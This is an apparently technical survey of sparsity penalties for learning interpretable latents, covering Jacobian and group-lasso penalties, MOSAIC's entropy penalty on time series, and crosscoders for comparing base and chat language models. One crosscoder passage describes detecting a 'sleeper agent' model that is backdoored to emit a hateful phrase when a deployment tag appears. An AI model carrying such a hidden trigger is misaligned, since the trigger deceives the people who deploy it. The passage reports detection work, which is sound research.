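The paper's example is a Jacobian with two blocks of two factors each. If the blocks are two objects, A and B, in an image with eight pixels, the slopes are:

| Pixel | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
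| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

A₁ and A₂ each change four pixels, and so does their sum, because their effects on pixel 1 cancel. A model could therefore replace A₁ with A₁ + A₂ and keep the same number of nonzero slopes, so the count cannot identify A's two factors. For object B, replacing B₁ with B₁ + 2B₂ cancels the effect on pixel 6. That latent then changes four pixels instead of five, and the table's total falls from 15 to 14.

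Mixing the two objects in a latent always raises the number of nonzero slopes above the minimum. A and B share pixels 4 and 5, but a latent that combines them changes at least five pixels, even with the most favourable cancellations. Any set of four latents that includes such a mixture has at least 15 nonzero slopes. The lowest count thus determines which latents belong to which object, but not the individual latents of A.

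If every block is a single factor, the theorem recovers single factors. It is enough that each factor shares fewer than half of its pixels with the others, which allows some shadow, reflection or partial occlusion. A match in every small neighbourhood extends to the whole range under further conditions, chiefly that the possible settings of the factors form one connected region without holes. Rhodes and Lee did not find this step from local to global disentanglement on the dots.

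*Mechanistic Independence* presents its results as a theoretical justification for the JL1-VAE, but its theorem concerns the number of nonzero slopes, while the JL1-VAE penalises their total size. As with factor loadings, the two can favour different latents. Minimising the count is intractable, so the paper's experiments use a substitute called compositional contrast. This multiplies the lengths of an output's slopes for two blocks, and sums the products over all outputs and pairs of blocks. It worked well when few outputs depended on more than one block. As the overlap grew from 5 to 50 per cent, training became more likely to end in a bad solution.

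### From Jacobians to group weights

None of these experiments includes a group lasso on latent-to-group weights. In the most relevant one, Zheng and colleagues compared a sparse mapping with a sparse code in otherwise identical models, on images with known factors. The sparse mapping did better by small margins, which supports Ainsworth and colleagues' decision to penalise links instead of codes.

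One advantage of a penalty on group weights over a Jacobian penalty is that a zero column in W(g) rules out a latent's influence on group g for every possible input. A Jacobian penalty acts only on the codes that occur in training, and with ordinary gradient steps it leaves small slopes instead of exact zeros.

The Jacobian penalty needs no prior on the later layers, because rescaling inside the decoder leaves the slopes unchanged. As with group weights, only the KL term limits rescaling of the latents.

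Group weights have the same ambiguity inside blocks, as with reaching and waving in the four-jointed figure. Larger groups make it worse, because factors that affect different outputs may still affect the same groups, like the bars in the factVAE's quadrants. When a dataset allows a choice of groups, finer ones therefore give the penalty more information about the factors, but they leave a longer table to read.

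## Group lasso against an entropy penalty in scientific time series

In many scientific recordings, every variable has its own name, such as the pressure in one pipe of a chemical plant or the temperature of one patch of sea. Each variable can then be its own group, which is the finest grouping possible for a sparsity penalty. In *MOSAIC*, Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues (2026) model such data but decided against the group lasso, arguing that it encourages a latent to spread its influence over many variables. They penalise the entropy of each latent's influence instead.

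One of Fan and colleagues' datasets is a simulated RNA hairpin, a strand of 14 units (residues) folded back on itself. Eight residues form the stem, four form the loop at the tip, and two between them, called the closing pair, hold the end of the stem together. At each moment, the data contain the mean and standard deviation of each residue's distances to the others, 28 variables in all. The closing pair sometimes separates in the heated simulation. Fan and colleagues want to know which latent changes when this happens, and which residues it affects.

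### Latents first, links second

MOSAIC learns the latents in Stage 1 and their links to the variables in Stage 2. Stage 1 trains a VAE with an ordinary dense decoder and an additional prior for time series. This prior predicts each latent from the two previous time steps and the current regime, a label for whether the closing pair is intact or disrupted here. It treats the latents as independent given the past and the regime.

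That assumption rules out many mixtures, just as CLAP's labels do. If two factors vary equally while the pair is intact but only one varies more when the pair breaks, their sum and difference become correlated, which the prior does not allow. If the dynamics vary enough, unlimited data determine the latents up to reordering and a separate invertible transformation of each.

MCC depends heavily on how the regimes are chosen. On synthetic data with two states, Fan and colleagues got an MCC of about 0.85 when they used the current state as the label. It fell to 0.57 when the label was whether the system would leave one of the states within 50 steps.

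Stage 2 freezes the encoder and replaces the dense decoder with a sum of small networks, one per latent:

x̂ = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₙ(zₙ) + b

Each f_j takes a single latent and returns a contribution to all 28 variables. The influence of latent j on variable i is

A_ij = |f_j(+1)_i − f_j(−1)_i|

where +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the latent's mean. If moving z₃ from −1 to +1 changes the predicted value of a loop variable from −0.5 to 0.7, its entry in the table is 1.2. Rescaling weights inside f_j does not change this entry, so the loophole that Ainsworth and colleagues had to close in the oi-VAE does not arise here.

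An additive decoder cannot represent interactions between latents. Fan and colleagues prove that if the latents are independent, the best additive fit still recovers each latent's average effect on each variable, even when the latents interact. A variable that depends on a latent only through an interaction is therefore missing from the table. For example, the sparse VAE's synthetic test includes the feature 7z₁z₂. If z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean zero, neither has an average effect on this feature, so both of its entries would be zero.

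### The objection to averaged Jacobians

One could instead keep a dense decoder, penalise its Jacobian as Rhodes and Lee do, and average the absolute slopes over the dataset to get a table of influences. Fan and colleagues object that a slope can be large at some codes and near zero at others, so an average may hide real links or suggest false ones. They add that a dense decoder can still combine latents in ways that do not show up in the slopes at most codes.

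The objection applies more to reading the table than to training. The L1 penalty sums absolute slopes, so averaging them before or after summing gives the same result. But in the finished table, an average slope of 0.1 could mean a weak effect everywhere or a strong effect on a tenth of the examples. An additive decoder removes part of this ambiguity because a latent's effect on a variable cannot depend on the other latents.

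But MOSAIC's table can miss symmetric responses that averaged slopes detect. It compares only two values of each latent, so a response such as z², which is the same at +1 and −1, gets an entry of zero even though its average absolute slope is well above zero. Fan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the variance or range of f_j for symmetric responses.

### Concentrated and spread-out columns

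For each latent, MOSAIC divides the entries in its column of the table by their total, which gives shares p_i, and computes the entropy

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

H is zero if all the influence is on one variable, log 8 ≈ 2.08 if it is spread equally over the eight loop variables, and log 28 ≈ 3.33 if it is spread equally over all 28 variables. The Stage 2 loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the average entropy of the active latents.

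Fan and colleagues compare this with the whole-latent penalty, a group lasso on the length of each column. Their main argument against group lasso is that it penalizes a latent less for spreading its influence over many variables. Suppose a latent has total influence α over D variables. If all the influence falls on one variable, the column is (α, 0, …, 0) and its length is α. If the influence is spread evenly, each entry is α/D and the length is √(D · α²/D²) = α/√D. For the hairpin, that is 0.19α, less than a fifth of the penalty for the concentrated column.

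When every variable is its own group, the pairwise penalty instead sums the entries, so it is α for both columns. Hurley and Rickard (2008) point out in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* that such a sum doesn't change when part of a large entry is moved to a small one. Their example is (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4), which both add up to 9. The entropy is 0.94 for the first and 1.06 for the second, so the entropy penalty favours the more concentrated column.

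The comparison changes if the two columns have equal summed squares instead of equal totals. With linear responses, the summed squares measure how much variance a latent explains, so this is the more natural way to compare columns that fit equally well. A column with one entry of size a then has the same summed squares as one with 28 entries of a/√28:

| Column over 28 variables | Whole-latent penalty | Pairwise penalty | Entropy |
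|---|---|---|---|
| Total α, on one variable | α | α | 0 |
| Total α, spread evenly | 0.19α | α | 3.33 |
| Summed squares a², on one variable | a | a | 0 |
| Summed squares a², spread evenly | a | 5.29a | 3.33 |

The pairwise penalty never favours spreading influence over groups. Spreading leaves the penalty unchanged when the totals are equal and raises it sharply when the summed squares are equal. Fan and colleagues' objection therefore does not apply unchanged to the oi-VAE. It would apply if all the outputs formed a single group, a special case in which, as Ainsworth and colleagues explain, the penalty only selects which latents to use. Within a group, the pairwise penalty favours spreading. For example, if a residue's two variables form a group, a column of (α, 0) has length α, while (α/2, α/2) has length 0.71α. This does not affect the list of groups, because the residue counts as one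 unit either way.

Even for the whole-latent penalty, the argument overlooks that the reconstruction error is a sum over variables, so it depends on which variables a latent affects as well as on its total influence. Fan and colleagues say that reconstruction fixes only the total, and therefore treats the two columns with total α as equivalent. But if a latent really moves only one variable, linearly, an evenly spread column with the same total explains only 1/28 of the variance that the latent causes. The spread column would have a lower total loss only if its saving in penalty outweighed nearly the whole benefit of having the latent.

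In the simplest case, with linear responses and uncorrelated latents, the whole-latent penalty multiplies every entry of a column by the same factor, as in block soft-thresholding, so the column's shape does not change.

For the same reason, the entropy penalty also conflicts with reconstruction. Differentiating H shows that the penalty increases every entry whose share exceeds exp(−H) and shrinks the rest. For a column with shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that threshold is 0.41, so the penalty increases the largest entry and shrinks the other two, even if all three effects are real. It pushes harder on an entry as its share approaches zero, which makes it good at removing small stray influences. But the penalty is always lowest when a column has a single variable, so only the reconstruction error keeps a latent linked to all eight loop variables.

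### Five seeds on a synthetic benchmark

Fan and colleagues compared the two penalties only on synthetic data, where they know the true links. Six factors drive 27 variables, 24 of which depend on one factor and three on two. Three more variables are pure noise. The responses are nonlinear but monotonic, and the effects of factors that share a variable add up, so the data suit an additive decoder. Three of the factors change between the regimes.

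The score for support recovery uses the three latents that differ most between the regimes. Each latent has to match one of the three regime-varying factors, with a correlation of at least 0.5. The score is then the fraction of its three most influenced variables that truly depend on that factor. A latent scores zero if those three variables have less than half of its total influence. With nine variables to check per run, five seeds give 45:

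| Penalty | λ | Support recovery | Correct variables out of 45 | Share of influence on the top three variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 50 | 0.978 | 44 | 0.685 |
| Group lasso | 10 | 0.822 | 37 | 0.632 |
| Group lasso | 50 | 0.867 | 39 | 0.643 |
| Group lasso | 100 | 0.911 | 41 | 0.642 |
| Group lasso | 1000 | 0.556 | 25 | 0.683 |

Entropy did best, but it got just three more of the 45 variables right than the best group lasso. The reported standard deviations are consistent with one mistake in one run for entropy and four mistakes over three runs for group lasso. The group lasso's score was still rising between λ = 50 and λ = 100, so its best setting may lie between 100 and 1000. The paper did not test values in that range or a pairwise penalty.

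MCC was 0.912 in every row because it compares the encoder's latents with the true factors, and the encoder is frozen before either penalty is applied. The oi-VAE applies its penalty while the encoder is still training, so the penalty can change which latents the model finds. MOSAIC's comparison tests which penalty makes the links of a fixed set of latents easier to read, and provides no evidence on whether group lasso helps or hurts disentanglement.

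In these results, moderate group lasso also concentrated influence rather than spreading it. The top three variables had on average 47 per cent of a latent's influence without any penalty, and 63 to 64 per cent with moderate group lasso. One possible reason is that the model had 12 latents for six factors, so several latents could explain the same variable, and the penalty could remove a stray link with little effect on the fit.

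At λ = 1000, group lasso concentrated the columns as much as the entropy penalty did, but often on the wrong variables. Fan and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage, which made whole columns so small that noise determined which entries were largest. The entropy penalty avoids this because it depends only on each entry's share of its column.

### Readable weights on the wrong latents

Fan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, again with five seeds:

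| Version | MCC | Support recovery | Share of influence on the top three variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MOSAIC | 0.912 | 0.978 | 0.685 |
| No sparsity penalty | 0.912 | 0.378 | 0.472 |
| No temporal signal | 0.765 | 0.400 | 0.771 |
| Dense decoder | 0.912 | 0.000 | 0.391 |

The version without the temporal signal has the most concentrated columns, but its latents match the true factors much less well, and fewer than half of the variables count as correct. Someone who saw only the influence tables would probably choose it as the most interpretable model. Its score is low partly because the scoring rule gives zero to any latent with no matching factor. But that match matters to a scientist, because a short list of variables is misleading if the latent behind it is not a real factor.

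The dense decoder's score of zero exaggerates how poorly it did, because the score gives no credit when the top three variables have less than 50 per cent of the influence. The dense decoder's top three had 39 per cent on average. The version without a penalty also averaged below 50 per cent, so its low score does not mean that it ranked the wrong variables first.

Khemakhem and colleagues' VAE, which has a dense decoder and used the true regime labels, scored 0.556 with the cutoff and 0.863 without it. Its largest influences were mostly on the right variables, but it also had many smaller ones. MOSAIC scored 0.978 with or without the cutoff, but only 0.511 when the top three variables had to have 70 per cent of the influence. Much of the benefit of sparsity on this benchmark therefore comes from removing small influences rather than from ranking the variables more accurately.

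### Results on the hairpin

MOSAIC had four latents for the hairpin, and Fan and colleagues picked the one whose mean differed most between the regimes, relative to its spread. In the run they illustrate, this is z₃, whose four largest influences are all on loop variables. Over five seeds, 88 per cent of the selected latent's top eight variables belonged to the loop, compared with 63 per cent for TDRL (an earlier temporal model with a dense decoder) and 75 per cent for a sparse linear method. Choosing variables at random would give 29 per cent.

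They consider the result consistent with an earlier simulation study, in which fluctuations of the loop coincided with disruption of the closing pair. In one of the five runs, however, the stem came first. The scoring also treats only the loop as correct. A latent that pointed to the closing pair would have counted as an error, although it would also have been a natural result, since the pair's contacts define the regimes.

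As a check, they redefined the regimes by contacts in the outer stem, and the selected latent then pointed to the stem. This suggests the method does not always pick the loop. But they also switched the input from distances to torsion angles, so the new regimes may not be the only reason for the change.

Interactions can also make the table of links unreliable while the latents remain good. In the synthetic data, stronger interactions lowered support recovery from 0.978 to 0.538, but lowered MCC only from 0.934 to 0.889. Fan and colleagues estimate that at least 16 per cent of the signal variance in the hairpin data comes from interactions that an additive decoder cannot represent.

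Learning the links also takes more data than learning the latents. On synthetic data, support recovery was close to zero with 50 or fewer samples per variable and reached 0.83 with 5,000. The hairpin data have about 5,600 samples per variable, though successive moments in a simulation are not independent. The method also found the expected region, the tropical Pacific, in a climate dataset with only 13 samples per variable, but sparse linear factors found it too, so this was not a demanding test.

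No real dataset in the study has known latents, so a failure of Stage 1 could go unnoticed. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested related methods on a physical system with known factors. They built a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers, a camera and light sensors, and controlled five factors: the three colour intensities and the two polariser angles. None of the three methods they tried recovered the factors consistently. One had an MCC of 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones, even though a model trained with the true factors as labels could predict them from the real images. The method for time series failed on both simulated and real data. Gamella and colleagues did not test MOSAIC's Stage 1, which uses different information, but their results are a reason not to assume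 its latents are correct.

### Where entropy falls short

The entropy penalty cannot remove a latent, because shrinking a latent's column leaves its shares, and therefore its entropy, unchanged. Without a further rule, the penalty would also concentrate the influence of every superfluous latent on some variable, which would look like a real finding. MOSAIC therefore ignores latents whose total influence is below one per cent of the largest latent's. A whole-latent group lasso needs no such threshold because it can set all of a latent's weights to zero.

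The threshold works less well when there are many spare latents. With 20 latents for six factors, support recovery fell to 0.733, although MCC was still 0.885. Some of the extra latents differed strongly between the regimes but influenced all the variables about equally. The threshold did not exclude these latents because they were too strong, and the penalty did not concentrate their influence on fewer variables. Because the penalty is an average, each additional active latent also weakens its effect on the others. Fan and colleagues advise using only moderately more latents than expected factors and skipping any latent whose influence is nearly uniform.

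The entropy penalty also favours splitting a factor into copies. A latent that influences two variables equally has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.69, while two copies that each influence one variable have zero entropy. The pairwise penalty is the same for both arrangements, and the whole-latent penalty is lower for the shared latent. Since Stage 2 cannot create new latents, this matters only if Stage 1 has learned redundant ones, which is more likely when it has more latents than it needs.

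The earlier paper *KAN* (2024) avoids these problems by defining entropy differently. It introduced networks that learn a curve for each connection between units. Its penalty combines the total size of the curves in a layer with the entropy of their shares of that total, so duplicate curves raise the entropy. In a test on a simple formula, the network produced many duplicates without the entropy term. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) also describes entropy as a supplement to a penalty on size. Fan and colleagues did not test such a combination, which might remove spare latents and shorten the columns of the remaining latents.

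Another alternative is a hard constraint. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) allows each variable to depend on only one latent and proves that the latents are then identifiable. This suits dividing a climate map into regions, but in the hairpin it would prevent a residue from responding to both a whole-molecule motion and a local one. MOSAIC allows such overlap, but its penalty does not limit how many latents affect the same variable.

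Finally, there is no proof that the entropy penalty finds the right links from a finite amount of data. Standard proofs for group lasso rely on convexity, and the entropy of the shares is not convex in the entries of the table. Fan and colleagues give a guarantee for a related additive model if no two latents share a variable and several technical conditions hold. The required sample size grows with the noise and the interactions, and shrinks as the weakest real effect gets stronger. But that model uses a group lasso with one block for each pair of latent and variable, so the guarantee applies to a pairwise penalty, which their experiments don't include.

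## Crosscoders for comparing language models

A group can also be a whole language model. Developers usually make a chat assistant by training a base model to continue text, then training it further on conversations (finetuning). *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can show what finetuning changed. It describes both models with one set of latents and penalises each latent for each model it affects. A latent linked only to the chat model should then represent a concept that the base model lacks.

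Such a claim is easier to check than most of the zeros in the earlier cases, because a researcher with both models can look for the concept directly in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and found that most of these latents were not specific to the chat model.

### One dictionary for two models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret, partly because models seem to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction belongs to one latent, which researchers name after the texts on which it is most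 active.

A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. Both models read the same text, and h(base) and h(chat) are their activations at one token. The encoder computes a single activation for each latent j from both:

f_j = max(0, e(base)_j · h(base) + e(chat)_j · h(chat) + b_j)

Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model, so the reconstructions, apart from a constant, are

ĥ(base) = Σ_j f_j d(base)_j and ĥ(chat) = Σ_j f_j d(chat)_j

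The models are the groups, d(base)_j is column j of the base model's latent-to-group matrix, and its length is the group weight. Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors of both models plus

λ Σ_j f_j (‖d(base)_j‖ + ‖d(chat)_j‖)

This is the pairwise penalty with each latent's lengths multiplied by its activation, so it encourages a sparse code as well as a sparse mapping. Ainsworth and colleagues wanted only the mapping to be sparse. The multiplication also avoids the oi-VAE's rescaling problem, because doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. But a crosscoder has no KL term, so its loss is the same for one shared latent as for two copies.

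### Why the lengths are summed

Lindsey and colleagues considered a whole-latent penalty that uses one joint length, √(‖d(base)_j‖² + ‖d(chat)_j‖²). They acknowledge that this might seem the natural choice and gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. They preferred the sum because it reveals latents specific to one model and keeps the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders. A joint length would lower the crosscoder's penalty merely for spreading a latent over several groups.

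Only the sum produces exclusive latents, because the two penalties have different slopes. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Under the sum, shortening the base vector reduces the penalty at a rate of 1. Under the joint length, the rate is about 0.1, and it falls to zero as the vector shrinks. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, confirm that a joint length does not produce exclusive latents.

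The groups can also be layers of a single model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because one latent could replace near-copies in many layers. However, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers around it. Their directions often changed from layer to layer, which a dictionary with one fixed direction per latent could not represent.

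To compare models, they trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder lengths formed three clear clusters, one of latents shared by both models and one of latents exclusive to each model. Each exclusive cluster had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in both models. Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

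*Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model.

### Why exclusive latents were hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive latents responded to seemingly unrelated texts. They reproduced the difference in frequency with synthetic activations made from known concepts. The difference appeared when a crosscoder with 1,024 latents had to learn 700 concepts, but not when one with 4,096 latents had to learn 450.

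They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent adds twice as much to the penalty as an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in two models instead of one. Sharing therefore doubles the net benefit of any latent that reduces error by more than it adds to the penalty. When space is short, an exclusive latent is worth including only if it is active often, which it can be by covering several concepts.

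To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared. These designated latents have the same decoder vector in both models and 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so they can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents were then active about as rarely as ordinary shared latents, and most had one clear meaning.

They also applied this version to a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour. This is good evidence that the method can find a known change, though they did not test whether each exclusive latent was absent from the other model.

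The two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings, and the designated shared latents did not change this. In the synthetic data, the pattern appeared when the models had the same concepts but used them on different tokens. Some "exclusive" latents may therefore come in pairs that represent one concept.

### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too. In one, complete shrinkage, the concept is so weak in the base model that the penalty shrinks the latent's decoder vector for that model to zero.

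Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions, one for French text and one for polite refusals. Each has activation 1 when its concept occurs and 0 otherwise, and λ = 1. If a concept contributes a vector of length a to a model's activations, the best decoder length t minimises (a − t)² + t, so t = a − 0.5, or 0 if a < 0.5.

| Latent | True length, base | True length, chat | Decoder length, base | Decoder length, chat |
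|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Polite refusals | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The refusal latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model contains the concept at 30 per cent of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.45 remains in the base model's reconstruction error. This is ordinary group-lasso shrinkage, but it is more harmful here because the researcher takes the zero to mean that the base model lacks the concept.

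### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but through other latents. In the simplest case, one shared latent gives the same loss as two copies, one for each model. A more realistic case is a concept that both models represent in the same way but use on partly different tokens.

Suppose the concept is apologising, and it is active in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 30, and only in the base model on 10. All activations and decoder lengths are 1. An accurate description has three latents: one shared, one for the chat model's extra uses and one for the base model's. But two exclusive latents can reconstruct the same activations:

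| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latent, active tokens | 60 | none |
| Chat-only latent, active tokens | 30 | 90 |
| Base-only latent, active tokens | 10 | 70 |
| Penalty | 160λ | 160λ |
| Total number of activations | 100 | 160 |

Both descriptions incur the same penalty, but the less accurate one leaves a latent free for another concept. When dictionary space is limited, training may therefore produce the split. The label "chat-only" would then be wrong on 60 of the latent's 90 tokens.

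In a trained crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's decoder vector in the chat model pointed in nearly the same direction as a base-only latent's decoder vector in the base model. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. The 109 pairs include only about 3 per cent of the chat-only latents, so they cannot account for most of the errors. The base model's reconstruction can also combine several latents to represent the same concept.

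### Latent Scaling

To test a supposedly chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues ask how well it explains the base model's activations. They keep the latent's activations and its chat decoder vector, and find the multiple β that comes closest to the base activations:

minimise over β: Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d(chat)_j − h(base)(x_i)‖²

Here x_i is the i-th token in its context. This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, so the answer is a simple formula:

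β = Σ_i f_j(x_i) (d(chat)_j · h(base)(x_i)) / (‖d(chat)_j‖² Σ_i f_j(x_i)²)

They compute a second β for the chat model's activations and divide the base model's β by it. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models. The division matters because a latent that correlates with other concepts can have a β above zero even where its own concept is absent.

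To find out why a latent fails, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations:

- **Error ratio.** The target is what the crosscoder leaves unexplained once latent j is removed. A high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. For the refusal latent, it is 0.45/1.5 = 0.3.
- **Reconstruction ratio.** The target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high ratio indicates latent decoupling. For the two-latent version of apologising, it is 60/90 = 0.67, because other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model on 60 of the 90 tokens.

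Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5, so both examples fail.

Latent Scaling tests for a concept along the same direction in both models. This is reasonable after finetuning, since 90 per cent of the shared latents in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder had closely aligned decoder vectors. But if finetuning moved a concept to a new direction, the concept could wrongly appear to be new. Minder and colleagues also point out that the method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts.

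### Most chat-only latents failed

They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. They labelled a latent chat-only if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, and found 3,176 such latents. A histogram of the relative lengths had the same three clusters that Lindsey and colleagues found.

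Of these latents, 2,132 (67 per cent) had a ratio above 0.6, so the base model largely shared the concept. That cutoff is lenient, and only 201 latents had both ratios below 0.4 and 13 had both below 0.2. The clean clusters were thus mostly a product of the penalty. The latents that failed most clearly were also harder to interpret.

The problem was not peculiar to this crosscoder. Minder and colleagues found the same signs in the one that Kissane and colleagues had trained, and they repeated the test on four more pairs of models. They also trained a second crosscoder on every pair with a selection rule, BatchTopK, in place of the penalty:

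| Models compared | Finetuned-only latents, length penalty | False | Finetuned-only latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

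The penalty performed worst when the finetuning was narrowest. When two models hardly differ, few latents are truly exclusive to one of them, but the penalty still produces latents that falsely appear exclusive.

### BatchTopK

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda developed for ordinary sparse autoencoders, limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder scores every latent on every token by f_j(‖d(base)_j‖ + ‖d(chat)_j‖). It keeps the activations with the nk highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, a token has 100 active latents on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer.

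The decoder lengths still affect which latents stay active, but they are no longer in the loss. The loss therefore does not push a short base vector to zero when that vector improves the reconstruction, which reduces complete shrinkage. The rule also discourages latent decoupling because it limits the number of activations. In the apology example, the accurate description needs 100 activations and the split one needs 160.

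In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, only one of the 134 chat-only latents was false. But the length cutoff misses most of the latents it is meant to find, so with BatchTopK, decoder length ranks latents well but can't be relied on to count them. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative chat lengths, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 for the penalised crosscoder. In the medical comparison, no latent passed the cutoff, but 55 had both ratios below 0.4.

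Minder and colleagues also tried selecting the top latents separately for each model. The standard rule favours shared latents, since it picks one that reduces the error by 0.6 in both models over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one. Separate selection removed this bias and produced more chat-only latents. However, it also increased decoupling without yielding more truly chat-specific latents, so some preference for shared latents seems useful.

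### Effects on the model's output

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting the model's output. To measure how much selected latents affect the output, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat model's version of those latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own. The baseline was the base model's activations with nothing added. They used 512 conversations and looked separately at the second to tenth tokens of each answer, where base and chat models differ most.

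The experiment compared the top and bottom halves of each crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific latents, ranked by relative decoder length. With BatchTopK, the top half, which contains about 2 per cent of all the latents in the dictionary, closed 50 per cent of the gap on the early tokens, while the bottom half closed 6 per cent. With the penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so decoder length did not identify the latents that matter.

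The penalised crosscoder had still learned useful latents. When Minder and colleagues ranked its latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well on the early tokens as the top half from the BatchTopK crosscoder. For both crosscoders, replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with that of the chat model closed 59 per cent of the gap over full answers and 78 per cent on early tokens. The penalised crosscoder therefore assigned many concepts to the wrong model but did not lose information about how the models behave.

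The penalised crosscoder reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than BatchTopK. On held-out data, it explained about 84 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations, against about 88 per cent for BatchTopK. For the two Llama models, the difference was about 5 percentage points. Shrinkage would be expected to have this effect.

Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the two models. Over full answers, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Much of the remaining difference may not consist of separate concepts that a dictionary of this size can learn.

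The chat-only latents from BatchTopK were easy to interpret. Some were active on false statements by the user, personal questions to the model or particular kinds of harmful request. When the team artificially activated a latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model first refused, citing safety precautions, and then answered. When they activated a latent for stereotypes instead, it warned about stereotypes before answering.

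About 40 per cent of these latents were mainly active on the special tokens that mark the start and end of user and model turns. Copying the chat model's activations at only these tokens closed as much of the gap as the top half of the latents did, or slightly more. Much of the chat behaviour therefore seems to depend on a few positions in the text.

All of these experiments used the middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters and focused mainly on latents specific to the finetuned model. They tested whether latents belong to the right model, not whether each latent captures a single true factor, so a chat-only latent that mixes two new concepts would pass Latent Scaling.

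### Models with different architectures

Lindsey and colleagues had suggested that crosscoders could compare unrelated models, but early applications only compared a model with its finetuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to compare models with different architectures. They used BatchTopK and found that, without a penalty on the lengths of the decoder vectors, latents no longer had a zero-length vector for one of the models. Even among the 500 latents most biased towards Llama 3.1 8B, Llama's decoder vector made up on average only 89 per cent of the two vectors' combined length.

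Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) therefore fixes which weights are zero before training, much like expiMap's hard mask. It reserves some latents for each model and shares the rest. A reserved latent cannot read from or write to the other model, so it is exclusive by design, but whether the concept it represents is also exclusive to that model still has to be tested.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC on synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The DFC recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. But it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive, or learned more latents that matched no concept. They accept these errors because, in a safety check, missing a dangerous difference is worse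 than investigating a false alarm.

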